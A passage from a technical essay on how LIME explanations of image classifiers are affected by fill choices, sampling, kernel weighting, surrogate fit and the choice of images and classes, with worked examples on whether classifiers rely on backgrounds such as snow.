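Agarwal and Nguyen report that LIME-G is also more accurate than LIME, with a localization error of 26.55% against 28.05% on ImageNet. They draw a box around the parts of the explanation above a chosen threshold and compare it with a box that people drew around the object. They measure the overlap with the same ratio that Schallner and colleagues used for infected blood cells, and count the explanation as an error if the ratio is below 0.5.

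Like the blood-cell score, this comparison doesn't measure what the classifier uses. If the classifier recognises wolves only by snow, a faithful explanation misses the wolf's box and counts as an error. A program that draws a box around the most prominent animal without running the classifier would score very well. Even a box around the whole picture has an error of only 38.56% (39.7% in the paper's table), because many ImageNet objects fill most of the frame. A lower localization error shows that a method points at objects more often, which may make its explanations less faithful when the classifier relies on background. Jain and colleagues caution similarly about their own highlighted foregrounds, since a model may be using features that people wouldn't choose.

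Two other measures in the same paper do use the classifier. The deletion score falls from 0.1355 for LIME to 0.1171 for LIME-G (lower is better). But Agarwal and Nguyen delete pixels by setting them to zero, so missingness bias affects the test as well as the explanation.

The saliency metric crops the picture to the smallest rectangle around the highlighted area, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it:

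s = log( max(a, 0.05) ) − log( probability for the crop ),

where a is the crop's fraction of the picture and lower is better. This formula can favour leaving out a background that the classifier needs. Suppose the whole picture of a wolf on snow gets a probability of 0.9, and a crop of the wolf, covering a quarter of the picture, gets 0.3. An explanation that highlights wolf and snow across the whole frame scores 0.11. One that highlights only the wolf scores −0.18, which is better, although cropping out the snow cost the classifier two thirds of its confidence.

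### Better generators and their limits

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replace LIME-G's inpainting model with a newer one, LaMa, and name the result LILI. They first tried eight fixed fills, including the average colour of neighbouring patches and the median colour at the picture's border. On a picture of a sticking plaster, none of the eight made the plaster the most important patch, but LILI did. This comparison uses one chosen picture, and their only evidence that the classifier used the plaster is a map of its gradients, which is another explanation method.

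Lindl and colleagues also found that hiding a patch may leave enough of the object visible for a good inpainting model to restore it. A mask over three rose hips missed a thin edge of each, and LaMa painted the rose hips back. Widening the masks by a few pixels solved this. But where a background patch borders an animal, a wider mask also removes a strip of the animal, and the effect of losing that strip is counted in the background patch's weight.

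The realism measure compares the features that an Inception network computes for masked pictures with those it computes for real ones. A smaller distance between the two sets of features means the masked pictures are more realistic.

| Method and fill | Distance from real pictures | Agreement between repeated runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, patch's own mean colour | 30.5 | 0.889 |
| LIME-G, older inpainting model | 56.5 | 0.723 |
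| LILI, LaMa | 6.7 | 0.852 |

LIME-G's pictures were less realistic than those filled with plain mean colours, so generated content isn't necessarily an improvement. LILI scored much better on realism, but a fill must also change the background. One that restored the original picture perfectly would score even better and would give every patch a weight of zero.

The last column gives the agreement between the patch rankings from ten runs, where 1 means identical rankings. Agarwal and Nguyen found the reverse, that LIME-G was steadier than LIME. One likely reason is that they compared LIME-G with grey fill, which damages pictures more than mean colour does. *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, a supplement to their paper, reports that the result also depended on the picture. LIME-G was steadier mostly on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, and LIME on birds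 and medium-sized objects.

Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many steps, produce more convincing content than LaMa, but Lindl and colleagues considered them too slow for the 1,000 or so masked pictures in a LIME run. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests explanations by repainting their top-ranked areas with one such model, Stable Diffusion. It repaints at most 50% of the picture, because beyond that the model often just adds another object. LIME hides each patch with a 50% chance, so roughly half of its masked pictures would exceed this limit.

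Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, use Stable Diffusion in a way that suits the background question better. They studied a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. They generated complete new scenes and pasted the original seals onto them, rather than filling random patches. This swaps the background, so it directly tests whether the detector relies on it. Combining 44 photographs with 15 kinds of scene gave 660 test pictures, and the detector no longer found the seals in 42 of them (6.4%).

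Losses varied widely between scenes. They were 31.8% on beaches, 18.2% on rocks and 15.9% in winter scenes, and these three account for 29 of the 42 losses. Offices and cities caused almost none. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that sand, rocks and snow sometimes obscured the seals' features, so some losses may be due more to poor visibility than to reliance on the usual background. The detector also labelled some clouds and studio equipment in the generated scenes as seals.

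Computing time is another reason to use diffusion models this way. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a figure of five days on one high-end processor for 50,000 generated pictures. At that rate, the 1,000 pictures for a single LIME explanation would take about 2.4 hours, compared with about 12 seconds for LILI. Fifteen new backgrounds would take about two minutes. Newer models are faster, but generating a few complete backgrounds will always take less computing than generating a thousand patchworks, and testing with them is closer to what the tester wants to know.

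### Comparing fills with a real alternative

Before relying on a background weight, a tester can repeat the explanation with several fills, such as mean colour, mid-grey and black, keeping the patches and the random masks the same. The tester can also count how often the classifier predicts each class for the masked pictures. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) treats the shift in a model's overall predictions under masking as a direct measure of missingness bias. If the classifier labels a fifth of the masked pictures of wolves, buses and teapots as jigsaw puzzles when the fill is grey, there is little reason to trust the explanation made with that fill.

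At least one comparison should replace the background with a realistic alternative, such as grass. The table gives the most likely interpretation of some combinations.

| Background weight with flat fills | Change in score on real grass | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large with all three | Large | The classifier relies on the background |
| Large with grey and black, near zero with mean colour | Large | It relies on the background's colour or brightness |
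| Large with grey or black | Small | It reacts to the paint, like classifier A |
| Near zero with all three | Large | The fills resemble the background in what matters, or the remaining patches make up for the hidden ones |

If replacing a region with grass changes the score only slightly, that result applies only to grass. For the classifier that measures brightness in the lower half, replacing the snow patch with pale sand (brightness 0.8) lowers the score by 0.025, while replacing it with dark forest floor (brightness 0.2) lowers it by 0.175. If there is time to test only two replacements, one should be close to the original background in brightness and colour, and the other should be very different.

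## Sampling, weighting and fitting the surrogate

Whatever the fill, a patch's weight also depends on which other patches are hidden at the same time. LIME's default sampler usually hides about half of them.

### How little the kernel favours nearby pictures

The kernel is meant to correct for this by giving more weight to pictures close to the original. At the default width, a half-hidden picture has a weight of exp(−(1 − √0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²)) = 0.50, compared with 1 for the untouched photograph. But this difference has little effect, because the sampler rarely produces pictures close to the original. Garreau and Mardaoui illustrate LIME with a photograph divided into 72 patches. Coin tosses hide 36 of them on average, and about 70% of the masked pictures have between 32 and 40 hidden. The kernel gives these pictures weights between 0.41 and 0.60, and across all the masked pictures it raises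 the average number of visible patches only from 36 to 36.8.

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) describes the samples as a shell around the photograph, with almost none close to it. Narrowing the kernel can't supply the missing nearby samples. With 72 patches and a width of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the other 999 pictures in a run would together count only about 2% as much as the original. The ridge penalty would then outweigh the data and pull every patch's weight towards zero. DEEL-AI warns users of its version of LIME about a similar failure, in which a width that doesn't suit the size of the input leaves all the pictures with almost no weight.

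### When the background gains weight and when it loses it

Two invented classifiers show how sampling so far from the photograph affects the surrogate's estimate of the background's influence. The animal consists of ten patches and the snow is one region. Both classifiers recognise the animal if at least eight of its patches are visible. The first outputs 0.9 for "wolf" if it recognises the animal *or* the snow is visible, and 0.1 otherwise, so the snow matters only when the animal is not recognised. The second outputs 0.9 if it recognises the animal *and* the snow is visible, and 0.1 otherwise.

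When coin tosses decide which patches are visible, at least eight of the ten animal patches are visible in only 56 of 1,024 combinations, or 5.5%. The snow changes the second classifier's output by 0.8 in these combinations, and the first classifier's output by 0.8 in the other 94.5%. If all masked pictures count equally, the snow's weight is 0.8 × 0.945 = 0.76 for the first classifier and 0.8 × 0.055 = 0.04 for the second.

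| | Snow as back-up | Animal and snow both needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop when the snow is hidden in the complete photograph | 0 | 0.80 |
| Snow's weight, patches kept with probability 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Snow's weight, patches kept with probability 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Snow's weight, patches kept with probability 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Background share, probability 0.5 | 73% | 13% |
| R squared, probability 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

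LIME's default thus overstates the effect of hiding the background when the classifier relies on the background only when the animal is hidden. It understates the effect when the background matters only if the animal is almost fully visible.

Keeping more patches brings the weights closer to what happens in the complete photograph. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, a study from April 2026, keeps each patch with probability 0.7 and makes 1,200 masked pictures per image, using networks that predict how authentic people will find AI-generated images. For the two invented classifiers, a probability of 0.7 would remove about a third of the error. The study doesn't compare 0.7 with 0.5, so it doesn't show how much the higher probability improves real explanations.

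Rashid and colleagues compare LIME's sampling with Shapley values, another way of dividing a score among patches. A Shapley value averages a patch's effect over every possible number of other visible patches, weighting each number equally. The snow's Shapley value would be 0.58 for the first invented classifier and 0.22 for the second. These values are closer to 0 and 0.80 than LIME's, but they are still averages over many pictures that look nothing like the photograph.

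A different problem arises when half-hidden pictures all get nearly the same score. Rashid and colleagues divided a photograph of a hyena, which the classifier recognised with 99.46% probability, into 50, 100, 150 and 200 patches. The scores varied enough with 50 patches for some to stand out, but as the number of patches grew, the scores varied less and the weights became small and nearly equal. The background share then mostly reflects how many patches lie outside the animal.

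Scores can also bunch at the top of the range. For a photograph of an indigo bunting, most scores stayed high with mean-colour fill, while black fill spread them over the whole range. Plotting the scores against the number of hidden patches shows both problems without further runs of the classifier.

### Why repeated runs disagree

Two runs on the same photograph, with the same patches and fill, give different weights because they draw different masks. The classifier normally gives the same picture the same score. When snow and animal interact in their effect on that score, the apparent effect of a snow patch depends on which animal patches were visible with it, and a limited sample doesn't balance these combinations perfectly.

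The size of this noise is easy to estimate. In n masked pictures, a patch is visible in about n/2 and hidden in the other n/2, and its weight is roughly the difference between the two average scores. If the scores typically differ from the surrogate's predictions by s (the residual standard deviation), the standard error of the weight is about

2s / √n.

With s = 0.2 and 1,000 pictures, the standard error is 0.4/31.6, or about 0.013. A 95% interval extends about 0.025 on either side of the estimate, so a background patch with a true weight of 0.01 cannot be reliably distinguished from one with no effect. Its estimated weight is negative in about a fifth of runs.

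In the earlier photograph, five animal patches have weights of 0.05 each and 55 background patches have weights of 0.01 each, so the background share is 69%. Suppose a second classifier has the same animal weights but ignores the background, and that s is 0.2 for both classifiers. Sampling noise gives each irrelevant patch an average absolute weight of about 0.01, which adds up to about 0.55 over the 55 background patches. Noise alone therefore gives the second classifier a background share of about 69%.

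Adding the background weights with their signs separates the two classifiers. The errors are nearly independent, so the standard error of the total is about 0.013 × √55, or just under 0.1. Within two standard errors, the total is 0.55 ± 0.2 for the first classifier and 0 ± 0.2 for the second. Detecting individual weights of 0.01 takes more samples. Reducing the standard error of each weight to 0.005 takes 6,400 masked pictures.

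### What the concentration theorem guarantees

More samples do eventually settle the weights. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that they approach a fixed limit, provided the classifier's scores are bounded. Leaving out numerical constants, for scores between 0 and 1 the weights are all within ε of the limit with probability at least 1 − η if

n ≥ ε⁻² · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η),

where d is the number of patches and ν is the kernel width. (The theorem bounds the combined error of all the weights, which is stronger than bounding each one.)

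This number of samples is sufficient but far too large to use. At the default width, e^(4/ν²) is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. For 72 patches, d⁷ adds another factor of 10¹³. Real explanations become steady with far fewer samples. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that the guaranteed sample size rises with more patches and with a narrower kernel. Doubling the number of patches multiplies it by at least 128, and narrowing the kernel raises it even faster. Someone who uses finer patches to follow an animal's outline, or a narrower kernel to make the explanation more local, should therefore expect to need more samples.

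As the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients converge to values that depend on how the samples are drawn and weighted. For the classifier that uses snow only as a back-up, coin tosses and equal weighting would give the snow a coefficient of exactly 0.76 in the limit. More samples would make the estimate of that number more precise, but would not bring it closer to the effect of hiding the snow in the photograph, which is zero.

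### What R squared can and can't show

The formula for R squared weights each masked picture by π:

R² = 1 − Σ π · (classifier's score − surrogate's prediction)² / Σ π · (classifier's score − average score)².

R squared indicates how noisy the surrogate weights are. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and R squared is 0.36, the residual standard deviation is 0.25 × √(1 − 0.36) = 0.2, the value used in the noise calculation above. Readers can therefore estimate the standard errors of a published explanation if it reports R squared, the spread of the scores and the number of samples.

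A low R squared means that adding up patch weights poorly describes the classifier's scores on the masked pictures. The patches may interact, or the scores may barely vary. A low R squared is a reason not to base conclusions on the weights, but it isn't evidence that the classifier ignores the background. The second invented classifier, for example, has an R squared of 0.14 and a background share of 13%, yet it fails completely when the snow is hidden.

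A high R squared, such as the first classifier's 0.91, is no more reliable. R squared also tends to rise with the number of patches, because the LIME software calculates it from the same pictures it used for the fit. Fitting 200 weights to 1,000 random scores would give an R squared of about 0.2. Calculating R squared on a few hundred new masks that were not used in the fit removes this inflation.

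Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, checked R squared in cases where they had strong evidence of what caused the prediction. The network they used detects singing from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a recording has at each pitch and moment. They made small changes to spectrograms that reversed the network's answer, then kept only the cases in which changing one of 20 segments was enough. LIME should have ranked that segment first, but did so in fewer than half of the excerpts. R squared was only slightly higher on average when LIME was right than when it was wrong, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

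Praher and colleagues compared a changed segment with the original, whereas LIME compared it with a segment filled with the mean value. A segment could matter in one comparison and not in the other, which might count in LIME's defence. But a user who wants to know why the answer changed faces the same mismatch, and R squared does not reveal it.

The authenticity study found a similar gap on images. Average R squared was about 0.44 to 0.60, depending on the network, and about 0.6 to 0.7 for an ensemble that averages the predictions of 60 networks. The study also mapped the ensemble's predictions by covering one small square of the image at a time and leaving the rest visible. These maps correlated with LIME's at only about 0.5 to 0.6, and the paper concludes that LIME isn't a viable substitute for them. The disagreement shows that a surrogate can fit fairly well and still produce a substantially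 different map, but it doesn't prove that LIME was wrong, because covering single squares is another explanation method with a different fill.

### Methods that make explanations steadier

The simplest way to reduce sampling error is to draw more masks, and quadrupling the number halves the standard error. *S-LIME* (2021) uses statistical tests to decide how many samples each explanation needs, instead of using a fixed number. This can greatly increase the computing time.

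In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) build the preference for nearby pictures into the sampler. Their GLIME-Binomial draws nearby pictures more often and counts all samples equally, instead of drawing distant pictures and reducing their weight. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they compared the top 20 patches from ten runs. LIME's Jaccard index (the number of patches two lists share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them) was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 patches. GLIME gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples.

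The size of this improvement may not carry over to the standard LIME software. Tan and colleagues state a kernel based on the number of hidden patches, while the software uses cosine distance. With 20 patches and a width of 0.25, their kernel gives a picture with half its patches hidden a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, compared with 0.50 under the software's formula. They attribute LIME's instability to these tiny weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate, but the penalty has little influence at the software's defaults. If their experiments used the stated kernel, they probably made LIME look less stable than it normally is.

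The same formula makes GLIME-Binomial's stability hard to interpret. At a width of 0.25, the method keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶), so it hides about one patch in nine million. A run of 1,000 pictures would almost always be 1,000 copies of the original photograph, and the runs would agree because they contained no information about the effect of hiding patches. At a width of 1, the probability is 0.73, which is much more sensible and close to the authenticity study's setting.

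Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding patches. This removes the need to choose a fill and keeps the samples close to the original. But it measures the classifier's sensitivity to slight changes in the snow, which may be small even if the classifier would fail on a grass background.

Rashid and colleagues use stratified sampling, in which they draw a probability between 0 and 1 for each masked picture and then keep each patch with that probability. Pictures with few, many or nearly all patches visible are therefore equally common. On 150 ImageNet photographs, this widened the range of scores, increased the contrast between weights and raised R squared on average. The hyena explanations also highlighted the same area at all four patch counts.

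However, to avoid changing what LIME estimates, Rashid and colleagues multiply each picture's weight by a factor that undoes the oversampling. With 50 patches, this factor is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a picture with two patches hidden, so the new nearby pictures hardly affect the fit. With 200 patches, by a rough calculation, 1,000 pictures then carry about as much information as 125 equally weighted ones. When 200 patch weights are estimated from so little information, the surrogate can fit noise, which can raise both contrast and R squared. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the explanations became more accurate, and they leave a more local version to future work.

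*BayLIME* (2020) adds prior knowledge to LIME. *Select Wisely and Explain* (2021) describes the result as a weighted sum of that knowledge and the estimates from new samples. If LIME estimates a snow patch's weight as 0.06, the prior value is 0, and both are equally certain, the combined weight is 0.03. In tests on house-price data, plain LIME's rankings agreed very poorly across 200 repeats when each run had fewer than 200 samples, and informative priors averaged out much of the noise. On photographs, a prior from people who expect a classifier to rely on the animal would pull every explanation toward that expectation, even when the classifier relies on the snow.

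In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) distinguish between runs that disagree on the sign of a patch's weight and runs that disagree on the patch's rank. Their method removes patches with unstable signs and hides the others with an adaptive blur instead of a flat colour. *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* repeated the work on three collections of photographs and confirmed that SLICE was more consistent than LIME.

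Removing unstable patches could hide a background effect that is spread thinly across many patches. In the two 69% examples, the background weights change sign between runs whether their true value is 0.01 or zero. If SLICE removed them all, the background share would be 0% for both classifiers. That would be correct for the classifier that ignores the background, but would miss a total background weight of 0.55 in the other.

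### Letting the surrogate represent interactions

None of these methods changes the weighted sum, which cannot express that snow matters only when the animal is hidden. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, illustrate this problem using a photograph that the Inception network labels "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. The two most important of its 11 patches have LIME weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. When only the first is visible, the probability is 77%. Adding the second raises it to 81%, an increase of four points rather than the roughly 30 its weight implies.

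LIMEtree replaces the weighted sum with a regression tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about which patches are visible and gives a score at the end of each branch. For the classifier with snow as a back-up, and with the animal as one region, a tree could be:

- animal visible: 0.9
- animal hidden, snow visible: 0.9
- animal hidden, snow hidden: 0.1.

A weighted sum fitted to all four combinations would give the animal and the snow a weight of 0.4 each, whereas the tree shows that hiding the snow makes no difference while the animal is visible. One tree can also hold the scores for several classes, so a user can see whether hiding the snow changes the prediction from "wolf" to "husky" or to something unrelated.

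Sokol and Flach show that such a tree can reproduce the classifier's scores perfectly under certain conditions. But it may need a separate branch for every combination of regions, which means four branches for two regions and 2,048 for 11, too many to read easily. It therefore works best with a few large regions, such as animal, snow and sky. Even a perfect fit applies only to pictures made with the chosen fill.

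### Repeating the run and reporting the uncertainty

A tester can measure the sampling noise by running LIME about ten times with different random seeds, keeping the patches and the fill the same, and comparing the total background weight with signs kept. Suppose this total averages 0.52 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The 95% interval for the average is then about 0.46 to 0.58, whereas a single run could have given 0.35 or 0.70. The report should give this interval, the number of masked pictures, the spread of their scores and R squared on fresh masks.

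Changing the random seed reveals only one of the three sources of uncertainty that *S-LIME* lists. The other two are the choice of settings and variation in the classifier itself, for example when a team retrains it. To check the sampling setting, the tester can repeat the runs, keeping each patch with probability 0.7 and then 0.9, and using more masks as the probability rises. At 0.9, each patch is hidden in only a tenth of the pictures, so reaching the same standard error as at 0.5 takes nearly three times as many masks, even if the residuals stay the same size.

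If the background's total weight falls steadily as more of the picture stays visible, the classifier probably uses the background mainly when the animal isn't fully visible. If the total rises, the background probably matters more when the animal is intact, and the default explanation understated its importance.

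## Choosing which images and which class to explain

These repeated runs all explain one class score for one photograph. In a small reproduction of the wolf and husky experiment, the choice of photograph and class determined whether the explanation gave the background any weight.

### A reproduction on three photographs

For a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, van Busschbach took 15 photographs of wolves on snow and 15 of huskies without snow from Google Images, shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels, and used ten of each for training and five of each for testing. The logistic regression used raw colour values instead of Inception features, so it had 49,152 numbers per picture and 20 pictures to learn from. Because this kind of classifier has a fixed coefficient for each colour value of each pixel, it can respond to white in the lower left corner but can't recognise snow regardless of its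 position.

In the ten test pictures, as in the training pictures, wolves stood on snow and huskies didn't, yet the classifier got only seven right. Random guessing would get at least seven right 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the classifier had learned to tell the animals apart by the snow.

Van Busschbach then explained three predictions, using SLIC patches, grey fill and 5,000 masked pictures for each. The classifier called a wolf on snow "wolf", a husky without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". In both snowy pictures the highlighted patches were almost all white, and several lay in the lower half. One exception was the wolf's brown leg, which the classifier may well have used, because most of the wolf photographs had some brown wolf in that spot.

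The thesis judges these explanations only by eye. This classifier's score, before the logistic function converts it to a probability, is a weighted sum of pixel values, so Garreau and Mardaoui's rule gives the exact weight that each patch should get for that score. Comparing LIME's weights with these would have tested more strictly whether the explanations match the classifier's behaviour on the masked pictures.

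The highlighted patches changed slightly with a new random seed, and also with 1,000 or 4,000 masked pictures. Black fill moved some of the largest weights to other patches. Van Busschbach thought the bias towards snow was still recognisable, but doubted that LIME would reveal subtler biases.

The thesis also seems to weight the masked pictures the wrong way round. It computes the Euclidean distance between each masked picture and the original and uses these distances as sample weights in the regression. It mentions no kernel to turn large distances into small weights. If the code matches this description, the pictures that least resemble the photograph count the most. Assuming that all patches contrast equally with the grey, a weighted average of about 60% of patches would be hidden, compared with about 30% under LIME's default kernel. This could have changed which patches ranked highest,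 but it can't explain the strangest result, which would have been the same under any weighting.

### The husky with no weights

For the husky without snow, every patch had a weight of exactly zero. Other huskies gave similar results. Van Busschbach explains that the classifier predicts "husky" unless white, or the brown of a wolf, appears in the right places. Painting patches grey never adds white or brown, so every masked picture was still classified as "husky" and the surrogate had no differences to fit. It predicted all 5,000 labels correctly, but its weights did not show that the lack of snow mattered.

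The exact zeros suggest that van Busschbach fitted the surrogate to the predicted labels. Probabilities would almost certainly have varied a little. Ribeiro and colleagues allow either, and an invented classifier shows how much the choice matters. Its raw score for "wolf" depends only on the brightness b of the ground:

z = 12b − 10, with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A husky stands on dark grass with a brightness of 0.3. The grey fill has a brightness of 0.5, and real snow has a brightness of 0.9. The ground is a single region.

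| Output for "wolf" | Grass visible | Grass painted grey | Weight of the grass | Real snow instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label (1 for "wolf") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.002 | 0.018 | −0.016 | 0.69 |
| Raw score | −6.4 | −4.0 | −2.4 | 0.8 |

The probability is so close to zero that a substantial change in the raw score barely moves it. Explaining the raw score instead shows that the ground matters. But the explanation can only assign weight to patches in the photograph, so the weight falls on the grass rather than on the missing snow. A viewer could conclude that the classifier has learned something about grass.

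Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study this kind of reliance in neural networks. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the picture lowers the neuron's activation. They point out that an explanation of class t can reveal such a concept only in pictures that contain it, and pictures of class t usually don't. They propose explaining class t on pictures of other classes as well. In the husky example, this means explaining the "husky" score on a photograph of a wolf in snow. The snow should then get a negative weight, which LIME's usual display would leave out.

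In an experiment comparing explanations with a direct test, Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured spot appeared beside every benign lesion and no malignant one. They penalised one network during training for any attribution to the spot in explanations of "benign". For another, they also penalised attribution to the spot in explanations of "malignant" on the same benign pictures.

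| Training | Attribution on the spot | Malignant lesions classified correctly, no spot | Same, with a spot added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 40% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty for "benign" | 8% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty for both classes | 7% | 88% | 43% |

Anyone who looked only at explanations of "benign" would have thought the second network was nearly free of the bias. But it still used the absence of a spot as evidence of malignancy, and it lost 71 points when a spot was added. Hesse and colleagues consider the third network largely free of the bias because it matches a network trained on unbiased data on pictures without spots. That seems too generous, since it still loses 45 points when a spot is added. The explanations came from gradients rather than LIME, but LIME also distributes a score only among things in the picture.

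An earlier paper, *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), also identifies features whose absence is critical to the classification. It calls them "pertinent negatives", a term borrowed from medicine and criminology. As Hesse and colleagues note, its image experiments used only handwritten digits, where absence means black pixels. Photographs have no such blank value, so the tester has to supply the missing snow by pasting it in or choosing a photograph that has some.

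### The predicted class and its rival

The same patch can matter for several classes. Sokol and Flach object that LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, which leaves users to relate the surrogates to each other with little to justify their conclusions. Suppose snow adds 3 to a network's raw score for "wolf" and 3 to its raw score for "husky". An explanation of the "wolf" score gives the snow a large weight, although the snow does not affect which of the two scores is higher.

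This follows from the softmax function, which most classifiers use to turn raw scores z into probabilities:

p(c) = e^(z of class c) / (sum of e^z over all classes).

Adding the same amount to every raw score changes no probability. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering a network so that activity in one corner strongly raises all its raw scores together. The predictions stayed the same, but gradient-based heatmaps made from the raw scores were badly distorted. LIME would have the same problem with raw scores, because its explanation of a sum is the sum of its explanations of the parts, so a corner of the background could get a large weight without affecting any prediction.

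Explaining the difference between two raw scores avoids this, since anything added to both cancels out. The difference is also easy to obtain from a classifier that returns only probabilities:

z(wolf) − z(husky) = log( p(wolf) / p(husky) ).

With two classes, the surrogate can be fitted to the log-odds of "wolf" against "husky". A positive weight then means that a patch raises the odds of "wolf", and a negative weight means that it lowers them, so one explanation covers both classes. With a thousand classes, the tester has to choose which class to compare against. The runner-up is an obvious choice, but the class that usually appears with the suspected background may be more revealing.

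### Probability or raw score

There is a reasonable case for explaining probabilities rather than raw scores. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that training aims at probabilities and that raw scores are only an intermediate step. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that when LIME fits a surrogate to raw scores, the surrogate's weights are further removed from the classifier's final decision.

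The same reliance on background can change the predicted probability a lot or very little, depending on the photograph. Suppose snow adds 4 to the log-odds of "wolf" in two pictures of wolves. In a sharp picture, the log-odds are 4 without the snow, so the snow raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.9997. In a blurred one, they are −2 without the snow, so it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. A tester who explains only confident predictions may therefore miss a reliance on background that determines the predicted class in harder images.

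A result about Grad-CAM, a method that makes heatmaps from a network's gradients, shows where the effect goes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the heatmap for the probability of class c is

p(c) · Σ p(k) · (E(c) − E(k)),

summed over the other classes k, where E is a class's raw-score heatmap. The heatmap is thus a set of contrasts between c and its rivals, which is useful. But if p(c) is 0.999, the rivals' probabilities add up to 0.001 and nearly erase every contrast. LIME partly escapes this, because hiding half of the animal usually brings the probability down from its ceiling. The snow's weight then mainly describes pictures in which the animal is hard to recognise.

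*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a case in which switching between log-odds and probabilities changes the order of important features. Log-odds are better for testing whether a classifier responds to the background, but the tester still needs the change in probability, or the number of predictions that change, to judge whether the response matters.

### Correct predictions and mistakes

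The choice of photographs also determines which hypotheses an explanation can distinguish. In the original experiment, a classifier that recognised animals and one that recognised snow would give the same answers for eight of the ten pictures and different answers for the two that were misclassified.

Explaining only a classifier's mistakes can exaggerate how often it relies on the background. Suppose a classifier makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 pictures, and the background causes 30 of them. Someone who explains only the mistakes will find that the background caused 75% of the predictions they examined. Across all 1,000 pictures, the background may have caused just 3% of predictions, or far more if it also led to many of the correct ones. Finding out requires a sample that includes correct predictions.

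### From a few explanations to a claim about the model

Saying that a classifier relies on snow is a claim about all the images it will classify. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter for one prediction but not for the model in general, or the reverse. Their method, submodular pick, chooses a few explanations to represent the whole model. For text, it builds a table of word weights with a row for each document and a column for each word. A word's importance is the square root of its total absolute weight across all documents. The method then repeatedly adds the document whose explanation contributes the greatest total importance from words not yet covered.

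This doesn't work for images, because patch 17 in one image does not correspond to patch 17 in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested matching patches by features such as colour histograms but left the problem to future work.

Later attempts get around this problem in different ways. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) takes one internal feature of a network, finds the test pictures that activate it most, and runs LIME on each with the feature's activation as the score. For text, it averages each word's LIME weight over the whole validation set, but for pictures a person still has to look at the highlighted patches to find what they have in common. *Best of both worlds* (2021) scores the same concepts, such as a jersey, a floor or a basketball hoop, in individual pictures and for the model as a whole. Participants in its user study were 69% accurate without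 explanations, 65% with only global explanations, and 82% with both global and single-picture explanations.

A simpler solution for background reliance is to outline the objects in every photograph, which gives each one the same two columns, object and background. Labelling the ground by hand adds columns for snow, grass and so on. The signed totals for each column can then be averaged across photographs if the fill and the output scale stay the same.

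A general claim based on one explanation can be wrong for most other cases. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested this on text by turning claims about a model into rules they could check. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 3.1% of even more positive words had an attribution of at least 0.48, although the natural generalisation from this example is that they all would.

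Zhou and colleagues also simulated a reader who studies 1, 10 or 30 randomly chosen explanations and takes the middle 90% of positive words' attributions as the expected range. They tested this range on 1,910 other sentences. The last column below shows the chance that a randomly chosen word of any kind falls within the same range.

| Explanations studied | Positive words within the range | Any word within the range |
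| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 44% |
| 10 | 75% | 68% |
| 30 | 82% | 74% |

The rule becomes more reliable mostly because its range widens, and even after 30 explanations it gives little information about positive words in particular. A simulated reader who started from a belief about positive words did no better with more examples, with results of 63%, 71% and 66%. Submodular pick generally gave less reliable rules than random choice because it under-represents common words. A varied selection is good for discovering which features a model might use, but it can't show how often the model uses them.

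This test had no human participants, and attributions to words may vary more than attributions to large image regions. Still, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that users infer a model's global behaviour from local explanations, and local details from global explanations.

A claim that a classifier does *not* rely on background needs a large enough random sample of explanations. If none of n explanations shows a large background weight, the classifier could still rely heavily on background in up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of images, at 95% confidence. That limit is 63% for three images, 9.5% for 30 and 1% for 300, assuming each explanation is right.

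### Crossing animals with backgrounds

A good sample breaks the usual link between object and background. For wolves and huskies, the tester can cut 25 of each out of their photographs and paste every animal onto both snow and grass, which gives 100 pictures in four equal groups. Even wolves photographed on snow are pasted onto new snow, so that the effect of cut-out edges is spread evenly across the groups. The tester should draw the animals at random before looking at any predictions, and use several snow and grass scenes so that the result doesn't depend on one photograph of each.

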